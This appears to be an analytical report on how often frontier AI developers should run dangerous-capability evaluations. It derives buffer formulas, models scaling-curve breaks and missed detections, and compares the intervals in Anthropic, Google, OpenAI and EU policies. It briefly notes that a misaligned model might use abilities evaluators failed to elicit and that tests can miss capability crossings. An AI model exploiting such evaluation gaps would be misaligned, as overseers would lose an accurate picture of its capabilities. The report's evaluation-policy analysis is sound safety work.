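In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the report covered, those of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report found that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk.

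| Date | Months after October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | Mythos Preview scores 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend |
| August 2026 | 10 | Anthropic reports a research speed-up below a factor of 2 |
| November 2026 | 13 | METR estimates that progress has about doubled in speed |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The August figure describes how much AI speeds up research, and the other two describe how fast the models' scores rise. The significance of October 2025 also became clear only afterwards. Even so, the delays are long. If the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, scores would have been 3 points above the old trend in less than three months. Mythos Preview provided a strong public signal after six months, and people were still arguing after thirteen months about whether the speed-up had reached a factor of 2.

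In Anthropic's illustration of doubled progress, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, so a fourfold buffer lasts less than four months. A company that waited for agreement on the size of the acceleration would have used up that buffer three times over. METR's criticism of the August report also shows the problem with a central estimate just below the threshold. An estimate of 1.97 does not show that the true value is below 2, so the developer should raise the alarm when the upper end of its uncertainty interval crosses the threshold.

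People still disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, with substantial uncertainty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to below half. The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this model, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but twice as much if compute also doubles.

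If AI is the main cause, each stronger model may steepen the slope again, so the developer should treat the new slope as a minimum. If research compute is the main cause, the slope depends on how fast the developer can keep adding hardware, which it knows in advance. The developer should run the early evaluation without waiting to determine the cause.

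## Calculating the interval and the safety buffer

An alarm between evaluation rounds shortens the time a developer relies on a failed forecast, but the developer still has to decide in advance how far training may go between rounds and how much room to leave below the capability threshold. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers currently set this safety buffer in effective compute or in months. The right buffer depends on what can happen between a clean evaluation result and the day the safeguards are ready.

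### The buffer rule

Suppose a model scores just under the alert threshold. Training continues until the next round, and then for some time longer while evaluators analyse the results and engineers prepare safeguards. The model may also be more capable than the test showed, and capability may grow faster with compute than the developer forecast. If the developer expresses each of these as a multiple of effective compute, the buffer has to cover their product:

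B ≥ m × g^(d/12) × e × f

B is the safety buffer and m is the evaluation interval. Effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and d is the delay in months from the start of the next round until the safeguards are ready. The elicitation gap is e, and f is the allowance for forecast error.

With a fourfold interval, a two-month delay and ninefold growth a year, growth during the delay is 9^(2/12), or 1.44. If better elicitation would be equivalent to a threefold increase in compute, the buffer has to be 4 × 1.44 × 3, or about 17x, before allowing for forecast error. That is nearly 16 months of progress at this growth rate. Ninefold is a cautiously low figure, since *METR Time Horizons* puts the historical growth of training compute at three to four times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar estimates for algorithmic efficiency.

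To include forecast error in the buffer, the developer converts the error from points into compute. The hypothetical company's scores rise by 10 points each time compute doubles. A forecast 13 points too low, the one-in-twenty miss estimated earlier from published backtests, therefore equals 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5. This raises the buffer to 43x.

The hypothetical company had a fourfold buffer. Its effective compute doubled between evaluation rounds, then grew by a further factor of 1.83 during the three and a half months it needed to get results and put safeguards in place. Together, these amount to a factor of 3.66, which leaves only 1.09 for elicitation and forecast error combined.

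A developer with a fixed buffer can solve the rule for m. With a two-month delay, a threefold elicitation gap and no forecast error, a sixfold buffer allows an interval of 1.4x, which lasts less than two months. A fourfold buffer gives 0.92. A value below 1 means no interval is short enough, so the developer would have to change one of the other terms. If it had prepared safeguards in advance and needed only half a month for results, the fourfold buffer would allow an interval of 1.2x. Halting training while evaluators and engineers work has a similar effect.

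Multiplying the upper limits of all the uncertain terms is overcautious, because the terms are unlikely to all reach those limits at once. Suppose the elicitation gap has a median of 3x and a 5% chance of exceeding 10x, while the forecast has a 5% chance of being off by more than 2.5x. Using both upper limits gives a buffer of 144x. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the developer can instead combine the two margins on that scale by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and a buffer of 79x is enough in 95% of cases. The errors may not be independent, since one new technique can widen the elicitation gap and bend the scaling curve at the same time.

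### How large the elicitation gap is

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements to finished models by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. In one case, a small version of GPT-3 attempted each school mathematics problem 100 times and a second model picked the best answer. Together they beat a version of GPT-3 that had about 26 times as much training compute but no such help, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

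Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as web search, better prompts and scaffolds. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But competent evaluators already use many of these techniques, so the elicitation gap includes only the remaining gains. The figures also come from the researchers who introduced the techniques, and they had reason to choose favourable benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several techniques gains less than the product of their separate gains.

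METR (2024) used 195 tasks for AI agents to try to measure how much a model can still improve after competent post-training. With a simple scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, and a version with OpenAI's post-training completed 30%. METR raised this to 38% by adding its own prompts, tools and a reward model that chose among eight possible actions, but the gain was not statistically significant. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best agent raised the score about as much as OpenAI's post-training had, or about 25 points, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, METR's 8-point gain was equivalent to roughly doubling compute. METR expected that substantial further improvement was possible, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited public service.

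New training methods can be worth much more. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. For Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each was worth roughly √10, or a little over 3x. That supports the 3x in the example if users can give a model much more time to think than the evaluators did. If someone could also add a new stage of training, 10x is a better estimate, and the buffer rises from 17x to 58x.

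*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores depend on the number of tokens a model may use. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models larger token budgets, summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long, and let the models submit repeated answers. The table shows the average gain from using more tokens than evaluators typically allow.

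| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

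The small gains on software tasks are partly due to generous starting budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found no plateau on two simulated networks.

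Some models reach a limit beyond which more tokens barely help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. A developer therefore has to plot its own model's score against the token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluation has not found the model's limit.

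McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. Evaluations with a fixed budget may therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last. A constant elicitation gap shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope, but a growing gap makes the measured slope too shallow. If the gap grows from 3x to 6x while effective compute grows fourfold, the capability people can elicit advances as if effective compute had grown eightfold, but the developer's curve shows only the fourfold growth.

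The gap can also widen after a model has passed its test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Scaffolds by stronger models raised its accuracy by 31 percentage points on one platform, compared with 17 for scaffolds it wrote itself. When a stronger model comes out, people can use it to improve older models, including any whose weights they have stolen.

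The right value of e also depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, evaluators only have to match what human attackers could elicit, while a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that evaluators hadn't found. They see no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. One argument in the discussion of the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* is that a rough bound is still possible. Reinforcement learning should already have brought out most of a model's ability on the kinds of tasks it covered, so a developer can assume that better elicitation would make the model as good at messier tasks as it already is at those. This is a useful cautious assumption, but it doesn't cover an attacker who uses far more inference compute than the developer used in training.

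Threefold is therefore a reasonable central value for a model that evaluators have tested thoroughly with a large token budget, but it isn't an upper limit.

### A worked model of breaks

The forecast-error term f is based on ordinary forecast misses, but a break in the scaling curve can cause a much larger miss. The following model, whose numbers are all illustrative, shows how much larger.

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, and the capability threshold is 50%. The developer measures progress in logits (log-odds). The logit of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is −2.20 at 10% and 0 at 50%. If the score has risen by 2 logits with every tenfold increase in effective compute, the distance to the threshold is D = 2.20 / 2 = 1.10 tenfold increases, or a factor of 12.5.

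If the slope triples immediately after the test, the distance shrinks from 1.10 to 0.37 orders of magnitude, which is a 2.3x increase in compute. After a fourfold increase in compute, the model would score 80% instead of the forecast 27%.

A break is unlikely to come immediately, so let breaks arrive at random, at an average rate λ of 0.5 per tenfold increase in compute, each multiplying the slope by k = 3. Suppose the next test comes after x tenfold increases and the first break comes after u. By the next test, the model has made as much progress as u + k(x − u) tenfold increases would have produced at the old slope. It has crossed the threshold if this is at least D, which means that the break came early enough:

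u ≤ (kx − D) / (k − 1)

With random arrivals, the chance that the first break comes by u is 1 − e^(−λu). The chance of crossing before the next test is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−λ(kx − D) / (k − 1))

This applies when x is between D/k and D. If the step is shorter, the model doesn't cross even with an immediate break, and if it is longer, the model crosses without one. For a fourfold step, x is 0.602, so the break must come within the first 0.354 tenfold increases to cause a crossing. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.177), or 16%.

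| Growth before the next test | Score with no break | Score if the slope triples at once | Chance of crossing before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| 3x | 22% | 66% | 8% |
| 4x | 27% | 80% | 16% |
| 6x | 34% | 92% | 27% |

To find the longest step for a tolerance q, the developer solves for x:

x = (D + (k − 1)t) / k, where t = −ln(1 − q) / λ

For a 5% tolerance, t is 0.103 and x is 0.435, so the developer may let effective compute grow by about 2.7x. A smooth forecast would put the threshold 12.5x away.

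The formula counts only the first break. A second break would make the slope nine times the original. Allowing for it adds less than 1 percentage point to each chance in the table and slightly shortens the longest step for a 5% tolerance, to 2.6x.

### How the answer moves

| Change from the original model | Chance of crossing within 4x | Longest step at 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2.7x |
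| 0.25 breaks per tenfold increase | 8% | 3.2x |
| 1 break per tenfold increase | 30% | 2.5x |
| Breaks double the slope | 5% | 4.0x |
| Breaks multiply the slope by 5 | 21% | 2.0x |
| Starting score of 5% | 8% | 3.6x |
| Starting score of 20% | 24% | 2.0x |

The break rate has little effect on the longest step. Quadrupling it from 0.25 to 1 only shortens the step from 3.2x to 2.5x, because at a strict tolerance the step can barely exceed the distance that is safe even if a break occurs immediately. That distance depends on the size of the slope change and the starting score, so a developer should put more effort into estimating those two than the break rate. Allowing for second breaks adds less than 2 percentage points to the chances of crossing behind these figures, except at one break per tenfold increase, where it raises the chance of crossing within 2.5x from 5% to about 8.5%.

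At very strict tolerances, repeated breaks matter most. For a tolerance of 0.1%, the one-break formula allows 2.3x, but accounting for two or more breaks in quick succession reduces this to about 1.5x. The lower figure depends almost entirely on the model's assumptions about rare events, for which there are no data.

The step in this model includes growth during the delay, and the starting score should allow for the elicitation gap. A threefold gap is worth 0.95 logits at the old slope, which raises the effective starting score from 10% to 22%. At a 5% tolerance, total growth can then be at most 1.9x. Dividing by the 1.44x growth during the two-month delay leaves an evaluation interval of 1.3x, or about six weeks at ninefold growth a year. With no breaks in the scaling curve, the same calculation gives an interval of 2.9x, or almost six months.

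A developer that keeps its interval and widens the buffer instead will need a very large buffer. If the slope triples immediately, covering total growth of G takes a buffer of G³. With a 5% tolerance and the original break rate, the buffer has to be about G³/1.6. In the first example, G was 4 × 1.44, or 5.8, so the buffer is 120x, or about 360x with the elicitation gap. Halving the interval to 2x reduces the buffer to 45x, including the elicitation gap. Second breaks would add 1 to 3 percentage points to the risk in these two cases.

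### Where a break rate could come from

A developer could estimate the rate of breaks by dividing the number of past breaks by the growth in effective compute over the same period. The public Epoch Capabilities Index shows one break, in April 2024, in about four years of data. At ninefold growth a year, four years contain 3.8 tenfold increases, so the estimated rate is 0.26 breaks per tenfold increase. One break is very little evidence, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.007 to 1.5. At a 5% tolerance, the longest step is 12.5x if the rate is at the bottom of that interval and about 2.5x if it is at the top.

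Observing no breaks wouldn't establish the true rate either. If the rate were 0.5 breaks per tenfold increase, a developer would still have a 15% chance of seeing none in 3.8 tenfold increases.

Past breaks provide better evidence about the size of slope changes.

| Series | Change in pace |
|---|---|
| METR time horizons, October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Cyber time horizons, new estimate against old | 1.7 times |
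| Epoch Capabilities Index, April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| Reasoning models against others, three measures | 2 to 3 times |

These figures come from Epoch AI, except the one for cyber, which comes from AISI. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Three months later, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were isolated exceptions.

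Tripling is therefore at the upper end of what these series show, and doubling is closer to the middle. But the series all use dates, so a developer should recalculate these factors against its own effective compute before using one as k.

The assumption that breaks arrive independently is also doubtful. A new training method can bend the curves for cybersecurity, biology and software together, so a developer that counts three breaks on three tests may have seen only one event. And if AI speeds up AI research, future breaks may come more often than past ones.

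A break can also include a jump in level, as Epoch AI found for reasoning models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much, and once in a while ten times as much. A tenfold jump would leave the model in the example only 1.25x from its threshold. The five-month jump at Claude Mythos Preview was worth 2.5x, if effective compute grew ninefold a year. A developer knows which improvements it has put into the next model, so it can measure their combined gain first and start an evaluation round early if the gain exceeds the interval.

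### Setting an interval without a break rate

If a developer can't defend any break rate, it can drop the probabilities and assume the worst-case slope from the first day. The longest step is then 10^(D/k). For the model that scores 10%, this is 3.8x if the slope could rise by a factor of 1.9 and 2.3x if it could triple.

A second option is to lower the alert threshold. To keep a fourfold step safe against an immediate tripling, the developer has to set the alert at 2.6% instead of 10%. Evaluators need about four times as many attempts to detect a success rate that low. Davidson and colleagues describe an indirect version of this option in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold met once the model had passed half of the tasks.

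METR's *Pre frontier safety framework* is a template for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. A company using it sets low early thresholds, because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous capabilities, and fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute would take its models past those thresholds. This works best while the models are still far from dangerous, since the company then has room to assume a very cautious slope for the scaling curve.

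The third option is to take shorter steps, which reveals breaks in the scaling curve sooner. The best plan for most developers is probably to space full rounds by the worst-case step and lower the alert threshold only where cheap automated tests can measure small success rates.

### The costs of testing and the choice of tolerance

Suppose the developer in the worked model plans a fourfold step and considers an extra evaluation round halfway, at 2x. Without the extra round, the chance of crossing the threshold before a test is 16%. If the round reveals any break that has already happened, and the developer then stops, the chance falls to about 3%. The round is worth paying for if the average cost of an unprotected crossing is more than about eight times the cost of the round. This condition is easily met when a full evaluation costs a few million dollars and the threshold concerns biological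 weapons.

Staff time may limit evaluations more than money does. Evaluators can save some effort by running few attempts where the result is already clear and many where it is uncertain, which AISI's open-source tool optstop is designed to help with. They would save more by running automated tests in every round and human trials only when the automated scores come near the alert threshold.

An early alert also means paying for safeguards sooner. On the smooth trend, at ninefold growth a year, a model that triggers an alert at 10% is almost 14 months from the capability threshold. With the alert at 2.6%, the developer would start work on safeguards nearly two years before the threshold. This money is seldom wasted, because early safeguards still protect against a break in the trend or a missed capability. But if the policy requires the developer to halt training at every alert, a low alert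 level becomes very costly, and managers will be tempted to raise it. The policy can avoid this by using a low alert to start preparations and a higher one to stop training.

The 5% tolerance is the accepted chance of crossing a threshold unprotected, not the chance of a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of deployment, and recommends lower limits for worse outcomes. A 5% chance of crossing meets the 0.1% limit only if an unprotected crossing leads to catastrophe in no more than one case in 50. Risk also accumulates across capabilities. If a company sits just below five thresholds and accepts an independent 5% risk on each, it has a 23% chance of crossing at least one before the next round.

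### Simulations of tests that miss

Everything so far assumes that a round of tests will detect a model that has passed the alert threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when the tests may miss it. The paper places every AI system and every test on a single scale of danger. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects a danger, so it can be too low but never too high.

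The quality of the tests enters through a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which tests near danger level y detect a system that can reach it. If the true level is Y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

If the sensitivity r is constant, the chance that the tests have missed a crossing is e^(−r × distance), where distance is how far the system is past the threshold. The estimate settles at an average of 1/r below the true level. Bova and colleagues call this shortfall the bias and call the time between a crossing and its detection the lag.

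In the simulations, danger rises from 0 to 10 by one unit per time step, and the threshold is usually 5. The simulations compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results.

| Case | Crossing never detected, sensitive tests | Crossing never detected, weak tests | Average lag when detected, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level | Almost never | Just under 10% | 0.5 and 1.5 |
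| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | 40% | Just under 0.5 and 1.27 |
| Threshold above the point where sensitivity falls | More than 80% | More than 80% | About 1 |

The average lag of the weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when testing gets worse, because the average excludes crossings the tests never detect. A developer that measures only how quickly it caught past crossings could therefore believe its tests were improving when they were missing more crossings.

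Bova and colleagues also reversed the pattern, making the tests weak at low levels and strong above level 6. The estimate fell far behind the true level before the threshold and caught up only later, and the average lag grew by about one step. In another simulation, competition between companies reduced investment in new tests. The tests stayed accurate for a while and the shortfall shrank, but the shortfall grew quickly just past the threshold.

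They therefore recommend starting early and dividing a fixed budget at every step between tests near the current frontier and tests for a distant threshold. A developer that tests only near the frontier will fall further behind with each model, because it bases each new guess on estimates that were already too low. One that tests only for the distant threshold won't see the trend that leads there, and may conclude that it has plenty of time. Starting late would leave a developer building the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of how fast danger is rising.

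Bova and colleagues assume that a test which missed a capability will keep missing it, so repeating the same tests more often doesn't help in this model. Shorter intervals help against breaks, but only new or more sensitive tests reduce the shortfall. The buffer should therefore cover the shortfall as well as the elicitation gap. If one step of the simulation represents a fourfold evaluation interval, an average lag of 1.5 steps uses up a factor of 4^1.5, or 8, of the buffer.

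The sensitivities are invented, the single scale is a strong simplification, and the model leaves out false positives. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that they could not infer real sensitivities from them. A developer could start to estimate the sensitivity of its own evaluations by retesting old models with today's methods and counting how many of the capabilities it now finds are missing from its original evaluation records.

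## Checking the intervals in published safety policies

METR proposed in 2023 that AI companies publish policies for handling dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that now have one. Anthropic's policy originally set evaluation rounds at every fourfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's at every twofold increase and Google's at every sixfold increase. Later versions of these policies rely more on release dates, reporting deadlines and judgement. The buffer rule shows how much protection the original intervals gave, and how the replacements compare.

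### Anthropic

In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to trigger before a model became dangerous, with a safety buffer of 6x effective compute. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue while evaluators worked. If a test triggered before the stronger safeguards were ready, the company would pause training.

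Anthropic explained why the buffer had to exceed the interval, but not why the interval was 4x. The buffer was 1.5 times the interval, which at ninefold growth a year allows a little over two months for evaluation and leaves nothing for the elicitation gap. Anthropic dealt with that gap inside the test, by treating a model as dangerous if further training, at less than 1% of the original training cost, could make it dangerous. This covers the techniques evaluators know about at the time of the test, but not those people invent afterwards. The policy acknowledged this problem for later, more dangerous models, which might need a larger buffer or an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute.

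The 6x figure also applied after a model triggered an alert. If Anthropic then concluded that the model was more than 6x away from danger, the company could write new tests, update the policy and resume training.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, kept the 4x step, lengthened the interval from three months to six, and dropped the 6x buffer. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. It dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large it should be. Instead, evaluators would informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round.

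Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic began with a quick preliminary assessment. It ran a full round of testing if the model had gained 4x in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements by time because it had no better metric. It aimed to finish the testing and make a decision within about a month.

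If a model scored just below a capability threshold, version 2.2 also let the official in charge of the policy limit further training to less than 4x until safeguards were ready. This was sensible, since in the worked model of breaks the largest safe step was 3.6x for a model that started at 5% on the dangerous test and only 2.0x for one that started at 20%. But the official didn't have to use this power, and Anthropic didn't define "just below".

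Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally. Version 3.4, from July 2026, lets each report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. The public analysis can therefore be seven months old just before a new report appears. Effective compute grows 3.6x in that time at ninefold growth a year, and 13x at twice that rate of progress.

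Anthropic also promises an extra analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or if it discovers that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days. Neither trigger has a numerical threshold.

These deadlines are for publication, and Anthropic may well test more often. But the internal trigger leaves out chemical and biological weapons. A model's ability to help with a bioweapon would not by itself require an extra analysis until the model's release, although somebody could steal the model before then. In practice, such a model would probably also be much better at research, which would trigger the analysis.

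### Google

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google planned to run early warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). It aimed for one round of tests for every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A footnote defined a matching buffer, under which Google had to be confident that a model would set off the early warning before it was within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

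Google gave no reason for setting the interval at 6x in effective compute, but it estimated that such an increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. The rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens gives a similar answer. If both grow by the same factor, each has to grow by the square root of six, or about 2.45. A single new model with an ordinary increase in size could therefore span the whole interval.

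Google planned to have the first framework in operation by early 2025, but in February 2025 it published version 2.0, which dropped the 6x and three-month figures. In the new version, Google promised only to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly" and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. In footnotes, Google explains why it reorganised its safeguards and removed a category of risk, but not why it removed the figures.

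Version 3.0, from September 2025, tied the schedule to releases. Google would assess each new frontier model for its first external deployment, and assess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. It would use automated benchmarks at the end of a training run to check for either change.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, made a repeat assessment harder to trigger. A material improvement used to be enough, but now Google must also believe that the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. Google may skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if its managers accept the risk. It can also run lighter versions of its tests on intermediate models to check that they are still below the critical levels.

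The glossary in version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels. The thresholds still have to leave room for progress before the next assessment, but the wording suggests a buffer much smaller than 6x. Google no longer states the buffer's size, so outsiders can't check this.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework had the shortest compute step of the three. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company's promise to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", and prefers this interval to Anthropic's 4x. A forum post from the time, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, adds that OpenAI would fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities before each test and test it with and without its safeguards.

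OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also promised forecasts of how risks would develop, to give the company enough lead time to prepare safety and security measures. In the buffer rule's terms, OpenAI planned to shorten the delay after an alert as well as the interval before it.

Version 2, from April 2025, replaced this with tests before deployment and during development. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the methods changed because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so better models were coming out more often. OpenAI would therefore rely on evaluations it could run quickly for each release, and check them periodically with deeper studies.

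This reasoning fits the history of GPT-4o and o3, because a rule based on pretraining loss would have missed the difference in their capabilities. Separating quick tests from deeper studies is also sensible, but "periodically" sets no maximum gap between the deeper studies, the studies that would reveal a fault in the quick tests.

Version 2 does give one number for the pace of progress. A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and the company can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Three months at that pace would produce three generations of models. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, five times that rate would multiply it by almost 16 in three months. An evaluator who waited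 for this indicator to be confirmed would already have passed any published buffer. OpenAI pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman AI research scientist, which doesn't require the wait.

### The intervals in months

Several of these policies had both a compute limit and a calendar limit, and whichever comes first sets the interval. The table compares them at two annual growth rates from Anthropic's illustration: ninefold, and 81-fold, which is twice the rate of progress. The higher rate matters because METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed.

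| Policy | Compute limit | Months to reach it at 9x a year | At 81x a year | Calendar limit | Growth before the next round at 9x | At 81x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | 3.8 | 1.9 | – | 2x | 2x |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3 months | 1.7x | 3x |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3 months | 1.7x | 3x |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4x | 7.6 | 3.8 | 6 months | 3x | 4x |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None | – | – | 6 months, for a report | 3x | 9x |

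If effective compute had grown steadily at ninefold a year, Google would have tested before OpenAI, even though Google's threshold was a 6x increase and OpenAI's was 2x, because Google also had a calendar limit. Anthropic's 2023 policy required testing after a 4x increase or three months, whichever came first, and the 4x increase would have come first only if effective compute had grown more than 256-fold a year.

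Anthropic's 2024 change allowed the compute limit to affect the schedule. With six months between dates, compute reaches the 4x limit before the next date whenever growth exceeds 16-fold a year. At ninefold growth the limit has no effect, and at 81-fold it brings the next round forward from six months to less than four. The 4x rule was therefore the part of the schedule that would automatically respond to faster progress. When Anthropic removed it in 2026, the largest increase in compute between rounds at 81-fold growth rose from 4x to 9x.

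The extra analyses between reports may close much of that gap, but only if somebody at Anthropic decides that a model is significantly more capable. The old rule required measuring effective compute, which also involves judgement, but less of it.

Assuming that effective compute grows steadily makes calendar limits look better than they are. A company may train a model with five times the effective compute of its last one in a couple of months, between two scheduled test dates. In that case, only a compute limit that applies during a training run, as Anthropic's did in 2023, triggers a test in time.

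### What a 6x buffer can cover

Under the buffer rule, after allowing for a two-month delay and a threefold elicitation gap, a 6x buffer leaves an interval of only 1.4x if growth is ninefold a year. If growth is 81-fold a year, it leaves 0.96x, which is less than 1x, so even continuous testing would not be enough.

That calculation is unfair to a company that really pauses. Anthropic's 2023 policy and Google's 2024 framework provided for a halt if safeguards weren't ready, so the model would keep growing only until the results arrived. The next table assumes the results take half a month to arrive. It keeps the threefold elicitation gap and makes no allowance for forecast error.

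| Longest gap between rounds | Buffer needed at 9x a year | Buffer needed at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6.6x | 7.2x |
| 3 months | 5.7x | 11x |
| 4x | 13x | 14x |
| 6x | 20x | 22x |
| 6 months | 9.9x | 32x |

Only one entry fits inside a 6x buffer. A company that tested every three months, paused at once and faced ninefold growth would have had about nine days to spare. This is a respectable result for a schedule that Anthropic wrote in 2023 without publishing a calculation, but it depends on the calendar limit, because the 4x step alone would have needed a buffer more than twice as large.

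Google's footnote made the compute interval equal to the minimum buffer. If a model scored just under the alert threshold and its compute then grew by 6x, it could reach the critical level just as the next test began. The three-month limit would usually have prevented this, as it did for Anthropic.

A break in the scaling curve would use up the nine days immediately. Suppose capability starts to rise 1.9 times as fast with each doubling of compute, a change as large as the change in pace that Epoch AI found in its public index in 2024. If this happens just after an evaluation round, the next three and a half months of growth have the same effect as 3.4x growth at the old slope. To cover both this and the elicitation gap, the company needs a buffer of about 10x.

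Six months between evaluation rounds would require a 9.9x buffer even without a break in the scaling curve. Anthropic lengthened the interval and stopped stating a buffer in the same policy revision, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had moved its alert thresholds far enough to compensate.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, largely lets developers decide when to test their models. A company that signs the safety chapter promises a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market and lighter tests at "trigger points" along the way. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, but has to justify them. It also promises to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions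 such as when the model hasn't changed.

The code calls for a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for capability gained after the assessment. Both are terms in the buffer rule, but the code gives no figure for either. A developer could meet the six-monthly deadline while effective compute grew 3x or 9x, depending on the pace. The trigger points are therefore more useful than the deadline for anyone worried about breaks in the scaling curve, provided the EU's AI Office asks for the calculation behind them.

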